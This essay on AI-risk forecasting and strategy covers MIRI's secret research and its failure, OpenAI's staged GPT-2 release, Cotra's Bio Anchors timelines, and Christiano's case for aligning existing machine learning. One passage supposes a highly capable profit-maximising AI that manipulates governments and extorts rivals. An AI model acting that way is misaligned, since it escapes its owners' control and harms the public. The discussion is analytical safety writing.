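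These reasons depend on different timelines. Soares conceded that the danger of speeding up AI matters less if AGI is near, since a new theory would have no time to influence how companies build it, but saving researchers' time matters most in that case. MIRI's staff disagreed about dates, and Soares said he would not commit to a policy that was safe only if timelines were short. The rule had a benefit whether AGI was near or far, which makes it a sounder response to uncertainty than it may appear.

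He acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit and assess researchers, speed up the work of others, get criticism from scientists elsewhere and raise money, and that it would bring administrative and social burdens. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial and hoped to reduce only the harm to recruitment. They had kept MIRI from adopting the rule years earlier, but it now thought it could accept them because money was less scarce and outreach no longer seemed to be what it did best.

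### The research programme ends

Soares wrote in 2018 that nobody at MIRI expected the new research to fail soon. A year later MIRI reported that it had made steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. In December 2020 MIRI (2020) published Soares's verdict that the search for an alternative to gradient descent, the project he had been most excited about, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort.

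He was unsure whether the cause was MIRI's mistakes in execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the underlying theory. He decided to give up and look for something with a real chance partly because the work was moving too slowly, given when he thought AGI might arrive and how hard he thought alignment was. The expectation of early AGI, which had hurried the programme along, also helped end it sooner. Some staff left, others tried to rescue the ideas, and the leaders began to look for a new plan.

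MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, almost four times its 2017 budget. It had projected $6.8 million, and attributed most of the excess to moving staff and taking precautions during the pandemic. The total also included unrelated work, some of it public, such as Scott Garrabrant's mathematical framework for describing agents. MIRI gave no separate figure for the failed programme, so the total is an upper bound on what the programme cost that year.

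Failure alone doesn't make it a bad bet, since most ambitious research fails. In 2018 MIRI counted only three other teams dedicated to technical alignment, at UC Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind. When so few people are working on a problem, having one group try a very different approach is worth more than adding a little to the others' work. But even a complete success would have required AI companies to give up, or at least supplement, gradient descent, which was working for them. All of today's leading systems still rely on it.

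MIRI had a way to judge how well it could predict its own progress. In 2017 it published Soares's predictions for five areas of its public research, scored from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress), together with earlier predictions and results. His ten predictions for 2015 and 2016 were off by one point on average. For one area he predicted a 1 in 2016 and the result was a 4, and for another he predicted a 3 in both years and the result was a 1 each time. A group that misjudges a single year by that much should not be very confident about a programme lasting several years. MIRI could also have published such scores for the hidden work without revealing the research, but its 2020 account contained only an overall verdict.

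### Did the secrecy pay off?

MIRI's decision to keep its results private was a separate bet from the research, so the research's failure doesn't show whether the secrecy was right.

Critics' main complaint was that outsiders cannot learn from the failure. Soares's three possible causes have different implications. If the theory was flawed, other researchers should avoid it, but if MIRI carried it out badly, somebody else might try again. Outsiders cannot tell which happened because they know too little about what MIRI tried. For years MIRI was also the best-known group working on alignment, so its private conclusions about what would not work had more influence than those of an ordinary laboratory. MIRI's defence that half-formed ideas are of little use to others is reasonable for research in progress, but weaker for a finished project, where an account of what failed may be the most useful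 thing left.

A former MIRI researcher also objected to secrecy inside the organisation. A rule reportedly discouraged researchers from asking one another what they were working on, to conceal who had a secret project. The critic thought this protected almost nothing, since knowing that a colleague has a secret does not reveal any insight about AI, and staff could have admitted to having a secret project without saying what it was. A defender of MIRI answered that many researchers preferred silence because it saved them from tracking exactly what they were allowed to say. The critic replied that the rule was compulsory. If the account is accurate, the rule worked against the purpose of the secrecy policy, which was to let ideas move freely inside MIRI and examine them only before they left.

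Another defender stressed that the policy was meant to help researchers, and that they could publish work without much bureaucracy if everyone involved thought it should obviously be public. MIRI did publish some research each year, which gives this account some support.

Another argument against secret research, familiar from debates about military technology, is that outside experts cannot point out mistakes and powerful insiders can protect the mistakes they are attached to. These problems may take years to develop, because researchers trained in the open bring good habits with them. MIRI's case fits the argument only partly. Outsiders had no chance to correct the programme, but its two leading advocates gave it up themselves after less than four years and said so in public. Secrecy also does not always ruin an organisation. The US National Security Agency has worked in secret for decades,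 and probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a method of breaking ciphers, years before academics did.

Soares expected the policy to speed up research significantly on net, but two years later he gave slow progress as a reason for stopping. This is only mild evidence against his prediction, because the work might have been even slower in public. The predicted difficulty in raising money did not obviously arise. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, of which $4.38 million came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the field. Apparently a secretive group can still raise money if one large donor trusts it.

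It is much harder to establish whether secrecy prevented any harm. Nobody could misuse results that were kept secret, so the absence of harm is equally likely whether those results were dangerous or harmless, and it is not evidence either way.

MIRI could get better evidence by asking a few machine learning researchers to read the old work in confidence and judge whether it would have helped them in 2019. Somebody else might also independently publish the same ideas, and then anyone could see what came of them. MIRI's staff had worried before releasing an earlier result, logical induction, which is a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, but Soares wrote in 2018 that machine learning researchers were not using it. The secret programme also did not find a workable alternative to gradient descent, so it probably had less to leak than a successful one. The evidence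 so far suggests that the secrecy prevented little, but an idea could still prove useful to somebody five or ten years later, as Soares feared.

### OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in 2018 that MIRI's decision to withhold research was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. MIRI has published little such data. Three months after that comment, Clark and six others announced in a post that OpenAI would run its own experiment with withholding research, which did generate data.

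OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a program trained on 40 gigabytes of web text to predict the next word. It could continue a prompt for several coherent paragraphs, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam, so it released only a much smaller version. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights (the numbers set during training).

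None of those fears depends on when AGI will arrive. But OpenAI had predicted in its charter a year earlier that safety concerns would lead it to publish less, and it hoped the GPT-2 release would serve as a test case for the developers of more powerful models. So this was a bet that models would become more dangerous and that companies should practise withholding them before it mattered. OpenAI said it was not sure the decision was right.

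OpenAI then released larger versions over nine months. Size here means the number of weights, or parameters. OpenAI at first reported slightly lower counts for the three smaller versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Fear of misuse is the reason for withholding the full model |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train something similar |
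| August | 774 million | More than five groups have replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

Between stages, OpenAI shared the larger models with outside researchers. A Cornell University team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The average rating was 6.07 for the May model, 6.72 for the August model and 6.91 for the full model. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the August one, OpenAI became more willing to release it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that, with further training, GPT-2 could produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

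OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which it did not consider good enough to use alone. If one text in a hundred is machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of both human and machine texts, then out of 10,000 texts it will correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495. Only about one flag in six will be right. In August OpenAI had said that practical use would require at least 99.9% accuracy.

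OpenAI found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases of misuse. The smaller versions therefore seem to have done no obvious harm in their first months, when staged release was supposed to reveal any, though OpenAI admitted that it could not know about every threat. The finding is little evidence about the full model, which OpenAI released in the same announcement.

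Others quickly replicated GPT-2. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, described one case in its review of 2019. The independent researcher Connor Leahy said he had reproduced the model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. Several organisations also held back their own largest models. But between the August and November releases, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues at Brown University published a full-size copy, which they described in *OpenGPT-2*. Two master's students with no experience of language models had trained it using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and it scored about as well as the original on most tests. The team argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on replication being difficult, and that defenders needed large models to detect the text such models produce.

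OpenAI's caution therefore delayed public access to a full-size model by six to nine months. OpenAI had said it wanted to limit who would first reproduce the work and to give the field time to discuss it, and Leahy's case shows that it had some success with both. It could not have kept the technology from a determined group with $50,000 for much longer.

Many machine learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and damaging the open exchange that lets scientists check one another's work, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to develop norms, CSET reported. EFF, the American digital-rights group, left open whether withholding the model was right, but criticised how OpenAI had done it and warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI concluded that staged release and sharing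 models with partners were both worth repeating, MIT Technology Review reported. The field did not agree on firm rules for publication that year, though companies continued to hold models back, as Anthropic did with a chatbot in 2022.

The main advantage of OpenAI's policy over MIRI's was that OpenAI set a date for discussing its decision in public and eventually released what it had withheld. Anyone can now examine GPT-2 and decide whether the fears of February 2019 were reasonable. MIRI feared slower and less visible harms, which a nine-month trial could not have tested, but it gave outsiders no other way to test those fears.

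### Keeping a forecast private

MIRI published its shorter timelines in 2017 while it was beginning to keep its research secret. Some people may have kept timelines secret too. In an online discussion, one person recalled a confidential event in 2018, hosted by about two people who advised Open Philanthropy on AI or worked closely with it. By this person's account, the hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but asked everyone present to keep this quiet. They feared that if they spoke openly, others would conclude that AI was important to get into, but not that it was dangerous.

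This is one person's memory, without names or details, and nobody can check it, but the fear was reasonable. CSET noted that when OpenAI announced GPT-2, its refusal to publish the model attracted even more attention than the model's abilities. Warning about a technology also draws attention to it, and the people who become interested may not be the ones who heed the warning.

But silence harms everyone who relies on published forecasts to choose a career or make a grant. If five well-informed people expect AGI in 2030 and five expect it in 2050, the group's median is 2040. If the first five say nothing, outsiders see a median of 2050 and plan for AGI ten years later than they would if they had heard from everyone. Private forecasts are also harder to correct, because nobody can hold the forecasters to them when the date passes. If the recollection is accurate and such discretion was common,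 the published forecasts of the late 2010s make insiders' timelines look longer than they were.

### MIRI turns to the public

After 2020 MIRI's leaders had no research direction they wanted to make their main effort, which left them time to explain their thinking. In 2021 and 2022 they published discussions with other researchers about why they thought the situation was so bad. In 2023 MIRI made public advocacy its main work.

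MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained the decision in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). MIRI now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood how to make it safe. If they would not agree, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. Communication would support this aim, and research would continue at a lower priority.

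Shorter timelines were part of the reason. Some of MIRI's staff found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023, more impressive than they had expected, and thought it more plausible that companies could build a world-ending AGI with few or no new ideas. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was nine years until AGI, or about 2032, using the definition from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person said 52. In 2017, MIRI's researchers had thought there was a good chance that AGI would not arrive by 2035.

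The other reason was that people had begun to listen. Yudkowsky's article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The majority leader opened a meeting in the US Senate by asking the guests for their probability of doomsday. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan he knew of looked even worse.

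With a fifty-year timeline MIRI would probably have kept looking for a technical solution, so this decision did follow from the forecast. But it also depended on a receptive public, which MIRI had not foreseen. In 2018 Soares had written that explaining MIRI's thinking was no longer a priority, and five years later MIRI had to build up the staff and skills to do so. One reader asked why it relied on blog posts instead of peer-reviewed papers. When another answered that journals were too slow, a third pointed out that MIRI had held its views for decades. The quiet years did hurt MIRI's later outreach, though perhaps not by much, since ChatGPT changed the public's mind and earlier papers might not have.

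A MIRI staff member also criticized the move in a dissenting note added to the update, arguing that in the medium to long term MIRI could contribute more through research than through campaigning. The dissenter wanted technical work that regulators could use, such as safety standards, and expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from new laws within the next one to three years. Another critic, commenting on the post, predicted that MIRI would have little political influence and would only discourage people from technical work.

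## Open Philanthropy and the 2050 median

Critics say that Open Philanthropy, the foundation that supplied most of MIRI's income in 2020, expected powerful AI too late, whereas the early Singularity Institute is criticized for expecting it far too soon. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander's guide to the forecast at issue, says the foundation has $20 billion and probably most of the money in the field. If the foundation planned for the wrong decade, many of the people it funded did too.

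### How Cotra reached 2050

The forecast came from Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at the foundation. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) asked LessWrong readers for comments on a long report, and warned that it might contain errors and was not yet the foundation's institutional view. She defined transformative AI as software that would speed up world economic growth tenfold, as the Industrial Revolution did. The economy now grows by 2–3% a year, so it would have to grow by 20–30% a year, which would more than double it within four years.

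Cotra did not try to predict inventions. She asked when somebody could afford to train such a system, and in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she discussed using that date as a proxy for the system's arrival. The calculation has four inputs:

1. the computation needed to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic;
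2. how fast better algorithms reduce that requirement;
3. how fast computation gets cheaper;
4. how much a company or government will spend on one training run.

Nobody knows the first quantity, so Cotra estimated it from biology, which is why people call the report "Bio Anchors". The lowest anchor is the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and the highest is the computation performed by all animals over evolutionary history. Another uses the size of the human genome. The remaining three assume a neural network comparable to a brain, and differ in whether it must learn tasks that unfold over seconds, hours to weeks, or years. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, Cotra spread 90% of her probability over these anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all much too low.

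Cotra expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025. She expected spending to keep rising until one run cost 1% of the largest national economy's GDP, then to grow with that economy at about 3% a year. In her model, the chance of transformative AI by a given year is the chance that training it would cost no more than the budget for that year's largest run. That chance was 10% by 2031 and reached 50% in the early 2050s. Her own median was 2050.

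Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the foundation, relied on the report but not on its exact date. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* he called the method the best available way to get a best guess, and in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* he named it as the biggest influence on his timelines apart from trust in other people's judgement. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard but valued the method for the limits it puts on plausible dates.

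### Same model, different dates

Six years later, the report's structure looks better than its 2050 median. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the report's inputs with data from 2020 to 2025, which John Crox collected to check a later version of the model. Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation. Her large error was in algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year when she had expected about 30%. When all the inputs are multiplied together, the computation effectively available for training grew 10.7-fold each year, against the 3.6-fold she had expected.

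Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the input she spent least time on. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She suspected that progress would be slower on a broader task, so she lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years. This adjustment explains a bit under a third of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude, because even halving every 16 months is an improvement of only 68% a year. The rest came from using AlexNet as the benchmark. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be found, than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

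A rough version of the calculation shows how much this matters. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. Dividing the distance from there to each anchor by a constant rate of growth gives these dates:

| Anchor | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Year at 3.6-fold growth | Year at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
| Brain-like network, tasks of seconds | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
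| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2039 | 2030 |
| Brain-like network, hours to weeks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Brain-like network, years | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

Alexander's review gives 10⁴⁵ for the evolution anchor, but Cotra's text has 10⁴¹. Cotra's median is later than the 3.6-fold column suggests because she expected spending growth to slow and algorithms to run out of room for improvement. The last column has the opposite weakness, since spending cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely.

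Changing the inputs of the full model has a similar effect. Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Another researcher's adaptation gave 2036. Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version and got 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls replacing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own estimate soon after it came out and getting a median of around 2030. He thought she had greatly overestimated the computation required.

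Kokotajlo and Crox reached the same year by correcting different inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence for that year than it seems. Making both corrections would give a date before 2030, perhaps one that has already passed.

Yudkowsky asked Kokotajlo why he did not admit that the intuition came first, if the same model could produce 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo replied that he thought working with the model had changed his intuitions, but he found it hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

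Yudkowsky had attacked the method itself in an earlier essay. He saw no reason why the amount of computation in brains or in evolution should indicate how much an AI needs, and he expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. If current methods would not succeed until the 2050s, he argued, researchers would probably find better ones first. Alexander judges that no such new approach has appeared, but that Yudkowsky was basically right to expect earlier dates. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) counts test-time compute, the practice of letting a model work longer on each answer, as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. It also notes that nematode worms account for over 90% of the evolution anchor, and takes this as a sign that the estimates had become irrelevant to the question. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, so removing them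 barely moves the median.

That supports the median, but not the report's confidence in it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that the model used fixed values for algorithmic progress and the price of computation where it should have used ranges. Ranges would have shown that the least-researched input could move the answer by decades, and would have raised the probability of early dates.

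Cotra shortened her own timelines in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), giving a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. One reader was surprised that the implied probability dropped from 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040 to 1 point a year over the following decade. Another asked whether she still thought algorithms took 2.5 years to double in efficiency when newer data suggested one year.

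### Yudkowsky's accusation

Yudkowsky's (2025) *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* invited people to refute a view he had been sharing in private. He believed that Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists in general, had held badly mistaken beliefs about AI, that these beliefs "were in control of funding", and that the foundation had promoted them over saner ones. His examples were Cotra's median and Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He recalled staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the foundation's view and that MIRI should expect decisions on its funding to rest on them.

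Carlsmith, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, reached his figure by multiplying the probabilities of six steps, each assuming the earlier ones had happened: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Yudkowsky calls this the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", because splitting an event into many steps and hedging on each one almost automatically produces a low total. Raising the two 40% steps to 70% would triple the result to 16%.

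Yudkowsky wanted evidence that, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people who expected AGI sooner or thought the risk was higher had real power over large sums, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. He did not count tolerance of dissent, or a public concession that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared that concession to a man in an expensive suit telling the passengers of a sinking ship that it has a 10% chance of going down within a week. In a reply under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he said later opinions were not evidence because ChatGPT had changed which views lowered people's status.

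Part of Yudkowsky's accusation fails on his own terms. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, and that August Cotra published her median of 2040, then eighteen years away. By the time ChatGPT appeared, neither held the view that Yudkowsky attributes to the foundation. But they were speaking for themselves, and many people kept quoting the original numbers.

The replies about Oxford, which Yudkowsky had singled out, gave firmer evidence. In 2017 Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute there, had asked colleagues to draw their probabilities for AGI without seeing one another's. The eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, so the group's median was 2034. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, remembered that close advisers to Open Philanthropy expected AGI in ten to twenty years at the time, and that people around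 the foundation generally expected it sooner than Cotra's report forecast. His account fits the recollection of a closed event in 2018 at which advisers discussed short timelines in confidence.

One participant in the discussion said that many staff at the foundation had a median AI timeline of less than thirty years and put the risk above 10%. Many also thought it was easier to do good in worlds where AI came early and was dangerous, and this person estimated that most of the AI safety money went to work aimed at such worlds. Another participant thought most of the staff making these grants had put the risk higher than Carlsmith did. These are impressions, not based on a breakdown of grants, but the policy they describe is sensible. Under the break-even rule for plans S and L, a 10% chance of early AI justifies preparing for it if the gain when AI comes early is at least nine times the loss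 when it doesn't.

The case about public influence is stronger. Davidson's model existed as a spreadsheet by December 2021, according to someone who worked on it, and the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT's release. The foundation published it about two months after that release. The delay seems innocent, since the foundation's big reports usually took more than a year and went through a long expert review. But for most of the period Yudkowsky was concerned with, outsiders could read Cotra's 2050 median but not the analysis that moved it a decade earlier.

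Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who broadly accepted Yudkowsky's account of what people believed, saw the reports as earnest attempts to lay out reasoning so that others could challenge it. Yudkowsky agreed that the staff were earnest, but thought they had not realised how hard it is to stop one's timelines from drifting towards whatever funders and friends find acceptable. He cited a contest in which Open Philanthropy invited people to change its views and, he said, gave all the prize money to essays arguing for later dates and lower risk. The contest took place in 2023, so by his own rule it cannot count as evidence.

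### Who did better?

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, objected that Yudkowsky had treated a forecast of transformative AI as a forecast of AGI. Transformative AI would have to make the world economy grow 20–30% a year, which is much more demanding than matching people at intellectual work. Barnett still thought a median of about 2050 for transformative AI was reasonable, and his own was 2045. The report has therefore not failed in the way the forecasts for 2010 did. The evidence against its median is that its inputs were wrong and its author soon abandoned the 2050 date.

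Cotra did well compared with other forecasters of the time. In a tournament that closed in October 2022, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests, expected the largest training runs to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. Two years earlier, Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025. Experts in the same tournament first gave much higher numbers than the superforecasters, then lowered them after discussion. If people around Open Philanthropy had let the forecasters know which answers were welcome, as Yudkowsky suspected, the forecasters' numbers should have been closer to Cotra's.

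He himself gave few explicit dates after 2010. In 2017 he took the pessimistic side of an even-odds bet with Bryan Caplan on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, he guessed that scaling it up would not produce AGI and that AGI would take "surprisingly" long. He added that parents conceiving a child then "may have a fair chance" of seeing it reach kindergarten. A critic in the 2025 discussion calculated that such a child would start kindergarten in September 2028, and read the remark as a median of late 2028 for human extinction. Even odds and "a fair chance" both suggest a probability near 50%, but neither is a worked-out forecast.

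The critic thought there was about an even chance that AI able to destroy humanity would arrive after 2037, and argued that if it does, Yudkowsky's implied dates will look worse than Cotra's explicit ones. Yudkowsky's defence was that "I don't know" is a better answer than "a bunch of wrong stuff". He had told Cotra that neither of them knew when such AI would arrive, and had called her dates too late only because people insisted he name the direction of her error.

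This is a fair defence of his essay, but a funder who says "I don't know" still has to choose between paying for a doctorate and paying for a test of this year's model, and that choice treats some dates as likelier than others. Cotra's report at least let Kokotajlo find the number he disagreed with and replace it. Yudkowsky had put 16% on an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano, an adviser whose views were close to the foundation's, had put 8%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so the result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two.

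### What the money went to

If the 2050 median had controlled the foundation's spending, its grants should have favoured slow investments, such as training people and building theory. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists some grants of this kind, for scholarships, career advice and GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. But it also lists work on how to gain high assurance that an advanced system is safe, which would be useful whenever such systems arrived. This mixture suits a funder that thought advanced AI could arrive at a wide range of dates, and it gives little sign of which date the funder thought most likely.

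In 2020 the foundation funded MIRI, whose research programme was based on the need to move quickly. This does not contradict Yudkowsky's recollection, because Cotra circulated her report only that September, but the foundation was clearly willing to fund people with shorter timelines than hers.

22tom (2024), in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, spent a few hours in the public grant database and found that Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants had peaked in 2022. Grants in 2024 came to $28 million by late October, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. The rest had fallen by about 80% from its peak, which implies a drop from roughly $45 million to $9 million. A funder with short timelines would choose to test current models, but one acting mainly on timelines would hardly have cut everything else as AI sped up. Other constraints apparently mattered more. In a discussion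 under *lukeprog's quick takes*, posts by Luke Muehlhauser, who had moved from running MIRI to making grants at Open Philanthropy, one critic pointed to the main donors' reluctance to fund right-of-centre organisations.

Open Philanthropy's most disputed grant came three years before Cotra's report, so the report cannot have guided it. In March 2017 the foundation committed $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory little more than a year old, and Karnofsky joined its board. He had published the foundation's reasoning in 2016, giving transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. He thought a few broadly applicable methods, perhaps built on deep neural networks, might bring rapid progress across a very wide range of intellectual tasks. He warned readers that his closest technical advisers were friends and fairly junior researchers, among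 them Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Paying for a voice in one young laboratory makes far more sense if AGI may come within twenty years than if it is certain to take fifty.

The forecast behind the grant has therefore held up well, and OpenAI became one of the leading developers. Whether the grant did good is much less clear. One defender, writing about five years later, thought the money mattered little. He worried more that the grant had acted as an endorsement and drawn effective altruists into jobs at OpenAI, though he guessed that their presence had been good on balance because of their influence and safety research. A critic answered that he had left out the most important possible harm, that the grant had helped speed up dangerous AI development.

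## The bet on aligning language models

Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, joined OpenAI in 2017, the year of that grant, after a doctorate in learning theory. He eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. He had explained the reasoning behind this kind of work in a November 2016 essay, arguing that alignment researchers should concentrate on existing machine learning. MIRI, by contrast, was looking for mathematical foundations that would suit any kind of AI.

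### Why work on today's methods

Christiano called an AGI "prosaic" if it could replicate human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Developers would give existing learning methods far more computing power and adjust the settings until the result was good enough. He put the chance of this above 10%. Over the previous thirty years, learning algorithms with plenty of data had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that required an understanding of how to think.

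Christiano's argument did not need a forecast higher than ten per cent, because he thought a prosaic AGI would leave people in serious trouble. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial, error and reward, needs a reward that a computer can calculate, and nobody knew how to express human wishes as such a reward. His example was an automated company that maximises profit. Its shareholders might do well as long as they controlled its hardware and the law could restrain it, but a much more capable version could manipulate governments and extort its rivals. Researchers would not learn how to align a prosaic AGI by building it, since by definition they would learn nothing fundamental in the process.

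He also thought researchers could start at once, because the alignment proposals of the time depended only weakly on unknown details such as the exact design of the network. Even if every design needed its own solution, not knowing which one people would build would only limit researchers' productivity so much. If the most likely design had a 25% chance of being built, a researcher who worked only on that design would be right a quarter of the time, so knowing the answer in advance would make the work at most four times as productive.

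Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work would matter perhaps ten times as much if powerful AI arrived within fifteen years as it would if AI arrived later, because fewer people would have worked on the problem by then. By that estimate, a researcher who gives early arrival a 10% chance gets slightly more than half of the hour's expected value from the early case (0.1 × 10 = 1, against 0.9 × 1 = 0.9). AI that arrives early is also more likely to use methods that already exist.

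Timelines only partly drove this bet. A researcher who expected AGI in 2080 would have had much less reason to study the neural networks of 2016, but the warning that nobody knew how to align a prosaic AGI would have been just as true.

### Why build theory first

MIRI chose its problems by asking what it would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. MIRI (2015) gives the example of a computer the size of Jupiter, tasked only with filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how to write the program, even with that much computing power. It would need a model of the world in which it could find carbon atoms, and it would have to keep finding them after it discovered that atoms consist of smaller particles. MIRI concluded that the field lacked basic concepts, as Edgar Allan Poe did when he argued in 1836 that a machine could not play chess. Claude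 Shannon supplied the concepts needed for chess in 1950, decades before a computer beat the world champion.

MIRI also wrote that, although testing was essential, "trial and error alone won't cut it" for a machine smarter than its makers. For example, in 2002 two researchers used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The resulting circuit worked as a radio and amplified the signal of a nearby computer. It passed the test without doing what they wanted, and a simulation that left out radio waves would not have revealed the problem. MIRI also doubted that people could always get good behaviour out of a highly intelligent system by controlling its reward, which is close to what Christiano later tried to do.

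In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein chose subjects for this research that included how an agent should model a world that contains it and how it should make decisions. MIRI expected the results to be useful whatever form AGI took and whenever it arrived, but knew this was a gamble. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* compares the work to inventing calculus before anyone builds a rocket, and acknowledges that without calculus it may be hard to tell which lines of research are fruitful.

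MIRI gave machine learning some attention. Taylor et al. (2016) proposed eight areas of research on aligning advanced machine learning systems, and insisted that solutions should also work on systems much more capable than those that existed then. They had a low opinion of any safeguard that depends on a system not discovering some fact or strategy.

### What each side expected

Open Philanthropy had to decide how much of each approach to fund. Daniel Dewey, who led its technical safety work, published his reasoning in 2017, after the foundation had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down the case for MIRI's mathematics. He could not find anyone who had used a complete formal description of reasoning to design or repair a real AI system. He thought such theory was especially unlikely to apply if advanced AI came soon, because that AI would resemble existing machine learning.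 He gave the theory about a 20% chance of significantly helping if it matured and nobody did much else, and about 10% once he allowed for other research. He thought teaching systems to reason from human examples and feedback was more promising, but he still wanted to keep MIRI at its current size because few others would fund its work.

Nate Soares replied for MIRI that designers who lack a theory have to guess at important decisions, and that a small early mistake can last. For example, the C programming language's way of marking the end of a piece of text seemed harmless in the early 1970s but still causes security holes.

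In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, Christiano gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve AI safety on paper in advance. He guessed that failed alignment would cost about 10% of the future's expected value, though he called the number made up. He reached it by listing what could still go right: there might be no serious problem, ordinary trial and error might be enough, theory might solve the problem beforehand, or people might refuse to build a dangerous system. If each had an independent, even chance of working, all four would fail one time in sixteen. Christiano noted that they are not independent, since an incompetent society is likely to fail at several of them. Yudkowsky's objection to Carlsmith's multiplication also applies here, because a long enough list of ways to avoid a danger will make almost any danger look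 small.

| Question | Christiano | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Will AGI come from methods like today's? | More than a 10% chance | No firm view in 2015, more likely than before by 2017 |
| Will work on existing systems carry over to later ones? | Mostly, since few of the unknown details matter | Only in part, since testing cannot be enough for smarter-than-human systems |
| Can people align an AGI of this kind? | Unknown, with a fair chance of a solution in advance | Probably not, without a much deeper understanding of intelligence |

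### How learning from human feedback works

The method that Christiano and his colleagues developed, reinforcement learning from human feedback or RLHF, lets people teach a goal that they can recognise but cannot write down. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, used two neural networks. One chooses actions, and the other, the reward model, estimates how much a person would like them. Three processes run side by side:

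1. The acting network tries things out, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it towards whatever the reward model scores highly.
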